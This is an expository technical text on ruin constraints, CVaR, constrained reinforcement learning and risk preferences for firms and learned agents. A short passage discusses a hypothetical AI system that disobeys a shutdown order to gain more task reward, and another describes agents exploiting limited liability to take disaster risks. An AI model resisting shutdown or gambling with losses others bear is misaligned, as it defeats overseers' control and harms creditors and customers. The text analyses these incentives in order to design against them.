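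A firm can fail in more than one way, for instance by running out of cash or by losing its licence. If the chance of each is limited to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one happens can still be up to 2 per cent. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* instead considers a single limit on the probability that any of the constraints fails. This is usually what a board means, but it requires knowing how likely the failures are to happen together.

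*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner models what the firm would do after a bad event and what that would cost. It concludes that chance constraints are seriously deficient as a modelling technique and that people who apply them seldom take the necessary care. This criticism is strongest where the firm can recover, because the planner should then model the cost of recovery. Ruin leaves the firm with no recourse, though other people may still have to deal with its debts.

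### Losses beyond the limit

Suppose the system finds a plan D that sells cover against a rare catastrophe. It earns 60 with probability 99.1 per cent and loses 5,000 with probability 0.9 per cent. Its mean is about 14.5 and its chance of ruin is under 1 per cent, so under the 1 per cent limit it beats plan B. It also beats B with a penalty of 100, since the penalty does not grow with the size of the loss. (The plan looks better still to an agent that does not bear the whole loss.)

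CVaR, the average loss over the worst cases, shows the danger of plan D, for which it is nearly 4,500 at the 1 per cent level. For a normally distributed result, CVaR at this level is 2.67*s* − *m*. For plan B this is about 57, which is more than the reserve. B therefore passes a 1 per cent limit on ruin, but its average loss in the worst 1 per cent of years would close the firm. Only plan A, at about 23, keeps this average within the reserve.

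Calculating CVaR from its definition means finding the quantile first and then averaging beyond it, which is awkward when the plan itself is still under choice. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids the first step. With a worst share α and a loss *Z*, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_a \left\{ a + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(Z-a,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

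Raising *a* slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second term by *P*(*Z* > *a*)/α times that amount. The two effects cancel when *P*(*Z* > *a*) = α, so the minimum is at the quantile. The expression's value there is the quantile plus the average excess over it in the worst cases, which is CVaR.

Suppose that in a hundred simulated years the six worst losses are 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20. The worst 5 per cent are the top five, which average 50. Setting *a* = 30 in the formula gives 30 + (40 + 30 + 20 + 10)/5 = 50, while *a* = 40 gives 52 and *a* = 10 gives at least 52. The lowest value over *a* equals the average of the worst losses, so a computer can search over the plan and *a* together. If the loss is a convex function of the decision, any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. If the loss is linear, as for a portfolio, the problem becomes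 a linear programme. Minimising the quantile itself from simulated cases offers no such guarantee.

When results follow a bell curve, though, a CVaR limit is little more than a stricter limit on the chance of ruin. Requiring plan B's kind of result to have a CVaR of at most 50 at the 1 per cent level is the same as limiting its chance of ruin to about 0.4 per cent. In a related result, Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising CVaR, the quantile or the variance yields the same portfolio if losses are normal and the required mean return is a binding constraint. CVaR is more useful for lopsided results such as plan D's, but the far tail is hardest to estimate in these cases. A thousand simulated years contain only ten from the worst 1 per cent. Coleman and Li, who studied portfolios of derivatives, warn that optimising CVaR or the quantile can produce portfolios that do badly when the model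 is slightly wrong.

### How a limit can worsen the worst cases

Plan D is an invented example, but an optimiser may build a similar plan unprompted. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who maximises expected utility and must keep final wealth above a floor with at least a stated probability. The investor trades continuously and can in effect buy protection against any state of the market. A unit of money paid out in a crash costs more than one paid out in a boom, because investors want it more in a crash.

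The best policy under the limit splits the possible outcomes into three groups. In good states, the investor behaves much as they would without the limit. In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough protection to end at the floor. In the worst states, whose total probability is exactly what the limit permits, the investor buys no protection, because it is most expensive there and the limit does not require it. Protecting the middle group leaves less money for the other two, so large losses are larger than they would have been without the limit.

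One of their numerical settings has a floor at 90 per cent of starting wealth, a 1 per cent limit, a one-year horizon and logarithmic utility. By their formulas, the restricted investor's wealth in the worst 1 per cent of states is then about 11 per cent lower than an unrestricted investor's. Partway through the year, when the market has fallen but the restricted investor could still reach the floor, that investor also holds more shares than the unrestricted one in the hope of getting back to it.

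Replacing the probability limit with a limit on the present value of expected shortfalls below the floor reverses the result. The investor then buys partial protection in the worst states and ends up above the unrestricted investor there. (This limit is a close relative of CVaR but not the same thing, because it doesn't average over a fixed share of cases.)

The mechanism requires markets rich enough for the investor to shape the outcome in each state, so it does not apply to a firm with only plans A, B and C. Sudden market jumps also weaken it. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, find that jump risk pushes the investor towards insuring all states, though an investor who underestimates the jumps will unknowingly break the limit. A learned system with many available actions is closer to Basak and Shapiro's investor than to the firm,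 so limiting only the probability of ruin is riskier for such a system than for the firm.

### Constraints on a sequence of decisions

Such a system usually makes many small decisions a year rather than one, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next. A Markov decision process is the standard model of this. At each step the system observes a state *s*, such as the firm's reserve and open contracts, and takes an action *a*. It receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the probabilities of the next state depend only on *s* and *a*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each state.

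A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) and a budget *d*. In the usual form, which Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take as their point of comparison, the task is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\; E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

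where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less.

A common training method works with the multiplier. It holds λ fixed for a while and trains the system on the reward *r* − λ*c*. It then estimates the policy's expected total cost *J* and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + h\,(J-d)\},$$

where *h* is a step size. Overspending raises the price of cost and underspending lowers it. After the adjustment, training resumes.

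When this method is applied to the firm's yearly choice, with a cost of 1 for ruin, a budget of 0.01 and *h* = 100, the price starts at zero and the system picks plan C. Each round with plan C adds 8.7 to the price. After seven rounds the price is 60.8 and the system switches to plan B. Plan B is slightly under budget, so the price falls by 0.18 a round until it drops below 56, when plan C returns for one round and pushes it up again. From then on, about one round in 49 uses plan C. The average over all rounds respects the budget, but an engineer who stops training in a round that uses plan C deploys a policy with a 9.7 per cent chance of ruin. Real systems change their behaviour more gradually than this, but the remedy is still to test the final policy rather than the training average.

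When cost measures the size of losses, a limit on average cost can still allow a ruinous loss. Suppose the budget is 1 a year. One policy loses 1 every year, and another loses 100 in one year out of a hundred. Both have an average cost of 1 and meet the budget, but only the second can bankrupt a firm with a reserve of 50.

The budget does give some protection. By Markov's inequality, since costs cannot be negative, an average of 1 leaves at most a 2 per cent chance of a loss of 50 or more. To guarantee a chance of at most one in a thousand this way, the firm would have to cut the budget to 0.05, which would also forbid many small, harmless losses.

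A better fix is to assign a cost of 1 at the moment of ruin and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost then equals the probability of ruin, so the budget becomes a chance constraint. With discounting, the expected cost understates that probability. Under plan B with a reserve restored each year, for example, eventual failure is certain, but the expected discounted cost with γ = 0.95 is only 0.14 because most failures lie far in the future.

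Milosevic and colleagues replace the budget with a constraint on survival. In their method, each violation lowers the probability that the process continues, and the constraint requires a minimum probability of surviving to a random end time. The multiplier then becomes a constant bonus for every step survived. They also show that this constraint can differ greatly from an ordinary budget. Even in a problem with two states and two actions, the survival probability can stay the same while the average cost grows without bound. Their survival probability is a modelling device, averaged over the random end time, and they state that it gives no hard guarantee for any single action.

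### When nothing satisfies the constraint

As the last row of the first table shows, no plan meets the limit once the firm's reserve falls below 19.3, because even plan A then has more than a 1 per cent chance of ruin. The objective therefore does not determine a choice when the firm is in most trouble. A conventional solver would report that the problem has no solution. The training method above would instead keep raising the multiplier, because the chance of ruin exceeds the limit in every round. The reward eventually becomes negligible relative to the penalty, and the system minimises the chance of ruin, which is Roy's rule. If conditions later improve, the multiplier may take a long time to fall.

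The firm can meet the limit again if it is allowed to suspend business. But at a reserve of 15, the 1 per cent limit then leads it to stay idle every year, so it never rebuilds its reserve. With a penalty of 100 instead of the limit, it would choose plan A, because the plan's mean of 4 still exceeds the charge of 2.9 for its risk.

An ambitious board can also make infeasible demands. In Basak and Shapiro's setting, with the figures used above, the highest floor that any policy can maintain with the required probability is about 8 per cent above starting wealth. No amount of training will produce a policy that guarantees a 10 per cent gain with 99 per cent certainty. An objective with a constraint therefore needs a second rule for when the constraint cannot be met. The rule could be to refer the decision to a person, or to come as close to the limit as possible.

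### Strict priority for survival

The instruction to come as close as possible already ranks one aim above another. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for such rankings in general in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Their main example is a system that must shut down when told to, even if continuing would let it finish its work.

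A bonus for obeying an order must exceed everything the system could gain by ignoring it. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 25 outweighs one task, but a system with three tasks left could gain 30 by disobeying. The bonus therefore has to grow with the amount of work, which has no obvious ceiling. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the objective would no longer rank a well-done task above a botched one when the system obeys in both cases.

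The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way alphabetical order ranks words. Each option has a list of values, in this case obedience followed by task performance. The system compares options on obedience first and considers task performance only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because they lack a property of ordinary numbers, that enough copies of any positive quantity, however small, will exceed any larger one. Here, no gain in task performance can make up for a loss of obedience.

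Benavoli and colleagues also doubt that a system would learn this ordering from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the system learns whichever preference was more common and applies it everywhere. They suggest that designers build in the top layer by hand and have the system learn only the lower one, though they leave the implementation to future work.

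The scheme suits shutdown because a system either obeys or does not, so plans often tie in the first layer and the second layer can be used to choose between them. Ties are rare when the first layer is survival, because survival is a probability and two plans almost never have exactly the same one. A firm that ranks plans by survival first will choose A over B, but it would also drop A for a plan that earns next to nothing and has a chance of ruin of 2 in 100 million instead of 3. Benavoli and colleagues raise the same objection using the example of driving, which always carries some risk of killing someone. A robot with "do not kill" in its top layer could therefore refuse to drive out for a coffee. Their answer is to rely on surroundings that can bring the system to a safe state, as a qualified pilot does when the autopilot switches off. For a firm, that might mean a credit line or a parent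 company, which would lower the chance of ruin but would not create ties between plans.

Another reply is to ignore small differences in survival, but this can make the firm's preferences circular. If the firm treats chances of ruin within one percentage point of each other as equal, it prefers B to A, as a useful objective should. Benavoli and colleagues use a band of this kind elsewhere to describe a person who cannot tell two similar options apart. The problem appears when the firm also considers a plan E, with a mean of 12 and a 1.6 per cent chance of ruin. E beats B on the mean, B beats A on the mean, and A beats E on survival, so the firm's choice may depend on the order in which the system compares the plans.

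A threshold on the level of risk avoids the circle. Every chance of ruin up to 1 per cent counts as safe, and above that the plan with the lower chance is always preferred. The firm chooses B with a reserve of 50 and A with a reserve of 15. This rule is the 1 per cent limit with an added instruction for when no plan meets it. Strict priority therefore becomes usable by turning into a constraint with a fallback, and it keeps the constraint's sensitivity near the threshold.

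The threshold also has to apply to the firm's decisions as a whole. Suppose a system makes a thousand independent decisions a year and ignores any chance of ruin below 0.01 per cent in each. If every decision carries a 0.005 per cent chance of ruin, the system ignores the risk in all of them, but the firm has a 4.9 per cent chance of ruin within the year.

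## Agents that stop at ruin and organisations that go on paying

The objectives discussed so far count the whole of any loss, but in practice an agent's reward may count only part of it. Engineers usually train agents in episodes (separate runs of a task), and an episode often ends when the agent's money runs out. Any debt left at that point is not counted in the agent's reward, although the organisation may have to pay it. The agent then has limited liability, meaning that its losses cannot exceed its budget.

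The effect can be large. Plan D, which sells catastrophe cover, has a mean of only about 14.5 because it has a small chance of losing 5,000. If the agent's losses stop at the firm's reserve of 50, the agent's average reward from the plan is 59.

### Gambling and caution from one objective

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work out how a rational agent behaves in this position. The agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of rounds. It holds a budget *b*, which each reward *R* raises or lowers, and it stops for good when the budget reaches zero. Its expected total from round *t* onwards is

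$$v_t(b) = E\big[\max(-b,\,R)\big] + \sum_{b'>0} P(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b'),$$

where *b*′ is the budget after the round. The first term is the immediate reward with losses clipped at *b*. It favours gambles, because gains count in full and losses count only up to the budget. The second term is the value of later rounds, which the agent collects only if it survives, so it favours caution. Nobody has given this agent a risk preference. Both tendencies come from the rule that stops it at zero.

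The paper's example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward, budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
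| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant itself loses exactly 10 whether the bad result is a loss of 20 or of 100. It therefore compares only how likely the losses are, and prefers a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 to a 10 per cent chance of losing 20.

The board could supply the missing risk preference and still not get the choice it wants, because a lower risk tolerance *R* would not make the assistant choose the moderate answer. After clipping, the reward for either answer is 10 or −10, and the detailed answer is more likely to earn 10, so it has the higher expected utility under every utility function that rises with reward. With the exponential function and an *R* below about 3.8, the assistant would ask for more detail instead of giving either answer.

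A large budget removes the distortion. In the last round of the example, the moderate answer is best once the budget passes 50. For longer runs, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent maximises expected reward if its budget is at least the largest possible gain or loss multiplied by the number of rounds left. Much smaller budgets are often enough.

With a small budget and a long horizon, the agent takes the action most likely to keep it going, even if it must give up a lot of immediate reward, because ruin would cut off many profitable rounds. Near the end, an agent with a small budget has little future reward to lose, so it picks the action with the best gains and ignores the size of the losses.

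The theorem about caution assumes that the future is worth nearly as much from a low budget as from a high one. This is true if a few careful rounds can bring the agent out of danger, as the assistant can do by asking for more detail. A firm whose every plan carries a serious risk of ruin may have no such option, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that its system will be careful.

### How the horizon changes the choice

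Asking for more detail gives up 8 points of clipped reward but raises the chance of surviving the round by 5 percentage points. By a quick estimate, asking is better once the future is worth more than 160 points, or about 23 rounds at 7 points each. But a successful detailed answer also raises a budget of 10 to 20, whereas asking raises it only to 11. The assistant must ask eleven such questions before a failed moderate answer no longer ends the conversation. It therefore gives up the risky answer much later than the quick estimate suggests, somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds by Jarne Ornia and colleagues' calculation.

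They also derive a rough rule that the extra horizon needed to make the safer action optimal is proportional to the agent's expected total divided by the safer action's survival advantage. If that advantage is small, the horizon has to be very long.

This matters when an organisation plans further ahead than its agent does, perhaps because longer planning takes too much computing. Over thirty years, the example firm did best by following plan B and switching to plan C for the last five. An agent with a five-year horizon would choose plan C from the start, even if the firm meant to operate for decades. Charging that agent for every debt would not fix this, because its objective would still leave out the later years that the firm would lose if it were ruined.

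A second example in the paper shows how the better choice depends on the number of rounds left. A player with 1 dollar chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays 1 dollar and a gold coin that wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability. The gold coin has an expected value of zero, so a player who had to pay every loss would never choose it. If losses stop at zero and three rounds remain, starting with gold gives an expected final sum of 6.88 dollars, against 6.50 for silver. With ten rounds, starting with gold gives 10 dollars, against 11 for silver.

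Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on this game. With three rounds, the three models trained to reason at length (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to take their time and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver.

The paper presents this as an illustration, without statistical claims, and the published answers give further reason for care. The prompt never says whether an unpaid debt is cancelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that it was in the three-round game, but subtracted the full 10 dollars in the ten-round game. The same arithmetic would have led it to silver with three rounds too. So its switch may reflect a change in how it counted the debt, and not the longer horizon. (How models bet after actual losses is a separate question, which later experiments address.)

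### Why a heavier penalty does nothing

An engineer who sees the assistant risk a loss of 100 might raise the penalty to 1,000, but an assistant with a budget of 10 still loses only 10. The table compares this and other changes to the reward, again with one round left.

| Change to the reward | Ask | Moderate | Very detailed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 9 | Very detailed |
| The worst result costs 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 9 | Very detailed |
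| Separate charge of 100 for reaching zero | 1 | −2 | 4 | Very detailed |
| Separate charge of 200 for reaching zero | 1 | −12 | −1 | Ask |
| Bonus of 50 unless the worst result occurs | 51 | 57 | 56.5 | Moderate |
| Full losses, no clipping | 1 | 7 | 4.5 | Moderate |

A separate penalty for reaching zero is added after clipping, so the agent does respond to it. But both bad results end the conversation and incur the same penalty, so the moderate answer incurs it twice as often as the detailed one. Once the penalty exceeds 160, the assistant asks for more detail, and no penalty, however large, makes it choose the moderate answer.

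Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can rule out a bad result by rewarding the alternatives, provided that another action has no possible results in common with the one that risks it. Asking for more detail is such an action because its only result is a neutral user, and a bonus of just over 8 for that result is enough. They add that if the assistant could not ask for more detail, the designer could not guarantee that it would avoid the worst result at low budgets.

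That last claim seems too pessimistic. If the designer adds a bonus to every result except the worst, the moderate answer always gets it, because it can never produce the worst result, while the detailed answer gets it only 95 per cent of the time. Under the paper's formula for clipped rewards, the moderate answer scores higher once the bonus exceeds 40. This works as long as one action cannot lead to the disaster, even if it shares other results with the risky one. When every action could lead to disaster, a large bonus still favours the action with the least risk, but it cannot remove the risk.

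However, bonuses have side effects. If the assistant receives 50 points for every round without a disaster, it has a strong incentive to prolong the conversation. Penalising the assistant for the full loss is simpler wherever the designer controls the reward.

### Unknown odds, several budgets and imperfect planning

The agent in this theory knows every probability, but learned systems usually have to discover them, and doing so near ruin is dangerous. The standard model of this learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only from the options it tries. In a survival bandit, the agent must stop if its accumulated losses exhaust a budget. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the example of a medical trial that an ethics committee halts when patients do too badly.

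In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent can try poor options in early rounds and its average shortfall against the best option will still shrink towards zero over time. Riou and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this on every survival problem when the budget is small, because an early run of bad luck can end the process and forfeit all later rewards. Suppose the gambler with 10 units must choose between her favourable game, which she has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, and another with a 45 per cent chance. If she loses 5 units finding out which is which, her chance of ever going broke in the favourable game rises from 13 to 37 per cent.

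Riou and colleagues therefore look for methods that cannot do better on one problem without doing worse on another. To succeed, an agent has to favour options that look good from the start and build up its budget before it explores. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) gives the agent an explicit weight on avoiding ruin that the designer must set. Neither approach determines how much risk an organisation should accept while the system is still learning.

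The theory also has a single budget, but an organisation may have several. Suppose a firm with a reserve of 50 gives a trading agent an account of 10 and would refill it after a loss. An agent with many rounds ahead will protect the account as though emptying it would end everything, and so pass up trades the firm would want. Near the end of its run, the same agent may risk a loss of 100, which would ruin the firm. The agent may therefore take too little or too much risk for the firm, depending on whether the firm could absorb the loss that stops the agent.

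The quick answers in the coin game suggest that a weak planner may fail to notice its limited liability, but this is poor protection because better reasoning would remove it. A trained agent does not need to reason about its limited liability to exploit it. If its training rewards leave out unpaid debts, the actions that create those debts will look profitable.

### Gambling with creditors' money

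In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe the same incentive in human owners. They ask why an entrepreneur cannot put 10,000 dollars into a firm and borrow the other 100 million. Such an owner would favour investments with a small chance of an enormous payoff, since the owner would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses. The paper compares this position to playing poker with borrowed money and very little of one's own at stake.

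Suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose between two projects. One pays 110 for certain, which leaves the owners 10 after the debt. The other pays 160 or 40 with equal probability, which is 10 less on average. With the second project, the owners receive either 60 or nothing, an average of 30. They therefore gain 20 on average by choosing it, while the lenders lose 30. The owners' position resembles a call option, a right to buy the firm back from its lenders for the amount of the debt. Such an option becomes more valuable as the firm's results vary more.

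Lenders who foresee the gamble will pay only 70 for a claim that would be worth 100 under the safe project. The owners then bear the loss of 10 from choosing the worse project, so they have a reason to promise restraint and let lenders monitor them. Loan agreements often restrict dividends and further borrowing for this reason. But Jensen and Meckling think it would be almost impossible for lenders to write a complete set of restrictions without running the firm themselves.

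Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Jensen and Meckling quote Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, who thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice because a good investment usually benefits both shareholders and lenders. Jensen and Meckling reply that this is an empirical question. A Cato Institute brief on bankers' liability suggests that bankers may be restrained without extra liability by their reputation, by monitoring from depositors, and by the fear of losing the value of skills useful only at one bank. An agent whose objective ends with the episode has no comparable incentive to protect its reputation afterwards.

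Later work on contracts examines whether better pay could solve the problem. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008), in *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, study rare, large accidents that cost more than any manager could pay. DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, in *Risking Other People's Money*, find that managers who perform poorly will take disaster risks even under the best available contract. Investors have to cut the rewards of poor performers to discourage shirking, which leaves those managers with little to lose. A large bonus if the firm survives can help, but a manager with weak enough results loses any prospect of it and gambles again.

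Law and personal wealth limit a human manager's liability, so nobody can collect 5,000 from a manager who owns 50. A learned system has limited liability only if the reward calculation caps its losses, and an engineer can instead enter the full −5,000 in the training signal.

### Keeping the loss in the objective

The final reward of an episode should therefore include the whole loss, even the part that exceeds the agent's budget. It should also reflect what the organisation would have earned afterwards, since full liability alone does not correct a short horizon. Finally, it should include obligations that are still open. If plan D sells cover in December and the catastrophe comes in March, an objective calculated only to the end of the year includes the premium but omits the loss.

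For plan D, counting the whole loss lowers the agent's average reward from 59 to 14.5, not counting the firm's lost future. But the firm's owners may have limited liability as well. If they can't lose more than the reserve of 50, 59 is the correct average for them, and customers with unpaid claims bear the difference. An agent that serves only the owners' financial interest would still sell the cover. The board should decide whether the objective includes losses to customers and creditors, or a regulator should if the board has no reason to include them.

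## Deciding when only part of a risk preference is known

An objective that counts every loss in full still needs a risk tolerance *R*, which the example firm's board has never stated, though the directors may know something about it. Suppose they would accept a coin toss that wins 30 or loses 15, but would refuse one that wins 120 or loses 60. By the rule of thumb for the exponential utility function, *R* then lies between about 30 and 120. Plan C is never best in that range, because plan B has the higher certainty equivalent whenever *R* is below 187.5. The choice between A and B stays open, because A is better than B only if *R* is below about 44.

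### Ranking options only where every utility function agrees

The range from 30 to 120 is a simple preference set. In general, a set *U* of utility functions ranks a gamble *p* at least as high as a gamble *q* only if every function in the set does:

$$p \succeq q \iff E_p[u]\ \ge\ E_q[u]\quad\text{for all } u\in U.$$

If some functions favour *p* and others favour *q*, the two gambles stay unranked.

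John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, mentioned this possibility in 1944 but did not develop it. In 1962 Robert Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects every ranking the stakeholder does have. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, object that nobody can recover the original preference from such a function. For example, *R* = 60 respects every ranking that the board's range supports, but it also ranks B above A. A system that received only the number 60 would have no information that the board had left that choice open.

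Dubra and colleagues prove that using a set of utility functions avoids this loss. If the stakeholder's rankings satisfy independence and continuity, and the possible results lie in a bounded range, some set of utility functions reproduces those rankings and adds no others. A board's fixed 1 per cent limit on ruin violates both axioms, so no such set can represent it. The firm would have to apply the limit first, which removes plan C, and then use the set to compare the remaining plans.

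Stochastic dominance is the case where the set contains every utility function of a broad kind. A plan *X* has first-order dominance over a plan *Y* if every increasing utility function ranks it at least as high. This is equivalent to a condition on probabilities, which is that for every level *t*, *X* has no greater chance than *Y* of a result at or below *t*. Second-order dominance requires agreement only among increasing functions that are also risk-averse. The equivalent condition is that *X* falls short of every target by no more than *Y* on average:

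$$E[\max(t-X,0)]\ \le\ E[\max(t-Y,0)]\quad\text{for all } t.$$

When results are normally distributed, one plan second-order dominates another if its mean is at least as high and its standard deviation is no larger. Plan B therefore dominates a plan with mean 8 and standard deviation 30, and a system could discard that plan knowing only that the board dislikes risk. But dominance removes none of the firm's three plans, because the mean and the standard deviation both rise from A to B to C.

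The directors' two answers ruled out plan C only because we assumed that their preferences follow the exponential formula. A different owner might value every unit of money equally up to a gain of 59 and place no value on anything above it. This owner is risk-averse and would give the same two answers about the coin tosses, but would slightly prefer C to B (9.79 against 9.76).

### The worst case over a preference set

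An early paper, *Decision Analysis with Incomplete Utility and Probability Information*, combined bounds on the certainty equivalent of a simple gamble with a list of pairwise preferences. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) developed a general method that does not require a formula for the utility function. The stakeholder makes a series of pairwise choices. The preference set contains every utility function that fits those choices and has certain general properties, such as risk aversion. The system evaluates each option using the function in the set that is least favourable to that option, then chooses the option whose worst-case value is best. Later researchers call this approach preference robust optimisation.

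Suppose, for example, that the possible results are −40, 0 and 40. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so we can set *u*(−40) = 0 and *u*(40) = 1. This leaves only *y* = *u*(0) unknown. The board prefers a sure 0 to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of winning 40 and a 30 per cent chance of losing 40, so *y* is at least 0.7. But it prefers the gamble when the chance of winning is 90 per cent, so *y* is at most 0.9.

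Each answer is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities, and so are the requirements that utility increases and that its slope falls. With more possible results, *y* becomes a list of utilities and the inequalities become a system *Ay* ≤ *b*. If the system's choice *x* sets the probability of each result, finding the worst utility function for a given *x* is a linear program. The difficulty is that this minimum sits inside a maximum over *x*. Linear programming duality, as Delage (2015), in *Model Ambiguity in the Expected Utility Framework*, sets it out, replaces the inner minimum with a maximum:

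$$\max_{x}\ \min_{y:\,Ay\le b}\ y^{\top}x\;=\;\max_{x,\;\lambda\ge 0}\ -b^{\top}\lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+A^{\top}\lambda=0.$$

Two successive maximisations can be combined into one, so a computer can search over *x* and λ together. Each inequality has its own multiplier λ, which, like the price of ruin, measures how much the result would improve if that inequality were tighter. In the small case, an option that yields 0 with probability *x*₀ and 40 with probability *x*₊ has a worst value of *x*₊ + 0.7*x*₀. The multiplier is *x*₀ on the board's first answer and zero on its second, so the second answer doesn't affect the choice. When a decision changes the results themselves, Armbruster and Delage keep the problem tractable by using the fact that a risk-averse utility function never rises above its tangent lines, and they illustrate the method on a portfolio allocation problem.

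The option with the best worst case can depend on whether options are valued in utility or in money. Suppose the firm can take a sure 0 or a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of winning 40 and a 25 per cent chance of losing 40. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.75 whatever *y* is, while the utility of the sure 0 may be as low as 0.7, so maximising worst-case expected utility favours the gamble. Maximising the worst-case certainty equivalent, which is measured in money, favours the sure 0. Its certainty equivalent is always 0, while the gamble's can be as low as −6.7 if utility follows straight lines between the three results.

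The reversal happens because, once the utilities of the two extreme results are fixed, the least risk-averse function gives the sure 0 its lowest utility. Armbruster and Delage give separate formulations for worst-case utility and worst-case certainty equivalents, and a third that accepts an option only if its expected utility is higher than a benchmark's under every function in the set. For an organisation worried about ruin, certainty equivalents seem the safer default, since a precautionary rule should not select the gamble because of how utilities are scaled.

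### When the measure of risk is unknown

Some boards think about risk in terms of CVaR or a similar measure rather than a utility function. Delage and Li (2013), in *Accounting for Risk Measure Ambiguity when Optimizing Financial Positions*, argue that no such measure has been considered best practice since the financial crisis. Variance, for example, treats a gamble as risky even if every outcome is a gain.

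In *Minimizing Risk Exposure when the Choice of a Risk Measure is Ambiguous*, Delage and Li (2018) apply the worst-case method to a set of risk measures. They define the risk of a gamble as minus its certainty equivalent, so risk is the sure cash that must be added to the gamble to make it as acceptable as doing nothing. Besides completeness and continuity, they make three main assumptions: a gamble that is at least as good as another in every state of the world is no riskier, adding sure cash lowers risk by the same amount, and a mixture of two gambles is no riskier than the riskier of the two.

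These imply that diversification never raises risk above the weighted average of the individual gambles' risks. If we add to each of two gambles exactly the cash that its risk requires, both have a risk of zero, and any mixture of them has a risk of at most zero. The same mixture of the original gambles therefore needs no more cash than the weighted average of the two amounts.

The worst-case calculation uses gambles that the board has already accepted. Suppose a plan wins 40 if the market rises and loses 30 if it falls. If the board has answered no questions, the system must assume that the plan needs 30 in sure cash to cover its largest loss. If the board then says it would accept a gamble that wins 30 in a rise and loses 10 in a fall, the plan needs only 20. With that cash added, the plan wins 60 or loses 10, which is at least as good as the accepted gamble in both cases. In general, a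 linear program finds the least cash that makes a plan at least as good, in every state, as some mixture of accepted gambles.

We can also assume scale invariance, which means that a board that accepts a gamble also accepts any multiple of it. The plan's cash requirement then falls to 12.5. This assumption is hard to defend near ruin, since a firm with a reserve of 50 might well accept the gamble that can lose 10 but refuse one six times as large, which could lose 60.

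### Choosing while the set still disagrees

In the original problem, the firm still needs a rule for choosing between A and B. The table gives each plan's certainty equivalent at both ends of the board's range. A plan's regret at a given *R* is how far its certainty equivalent falls below that of the best plan for that *R*, and the table shows each plan's largest regret over the range. The last column averages each plan's certainty equivalent over the range, treating every value of *R* as equally likely.

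| Plan | R = 30 | R = 120 | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| B | −0.4 | 7.4 | 2.75 | 5.2 |
| C | −26.7 | 4.6 | 29.0 | −4.3 |

The worst-case rule picks A. Every plan has its lowest certainty equivalent at *R* = 30, so the choice is the same as if the board had stated 30, whatever the upper end of the range. The less the board reveals, the lower the bottom of the range is likely to be and the more cautious the system becomes. This is reasonable if taking too much risk is far worse than taking too little, but harder to defend when ruin is already controlled separately and excess caution only loses the firm income.

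The worst-case certainty equivalent also has an axiomatic foundation. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, recount how Cerreia-Vioglio and others showed which preferences have this form. Their main condition replaces independence with a weaker axiom that allows a special preference for certainty. The rule can therefore produce Allais's pair of choices, because a sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every function in the set, while a gamble is valued at the lowest certainty equivalent that any of them gives it.

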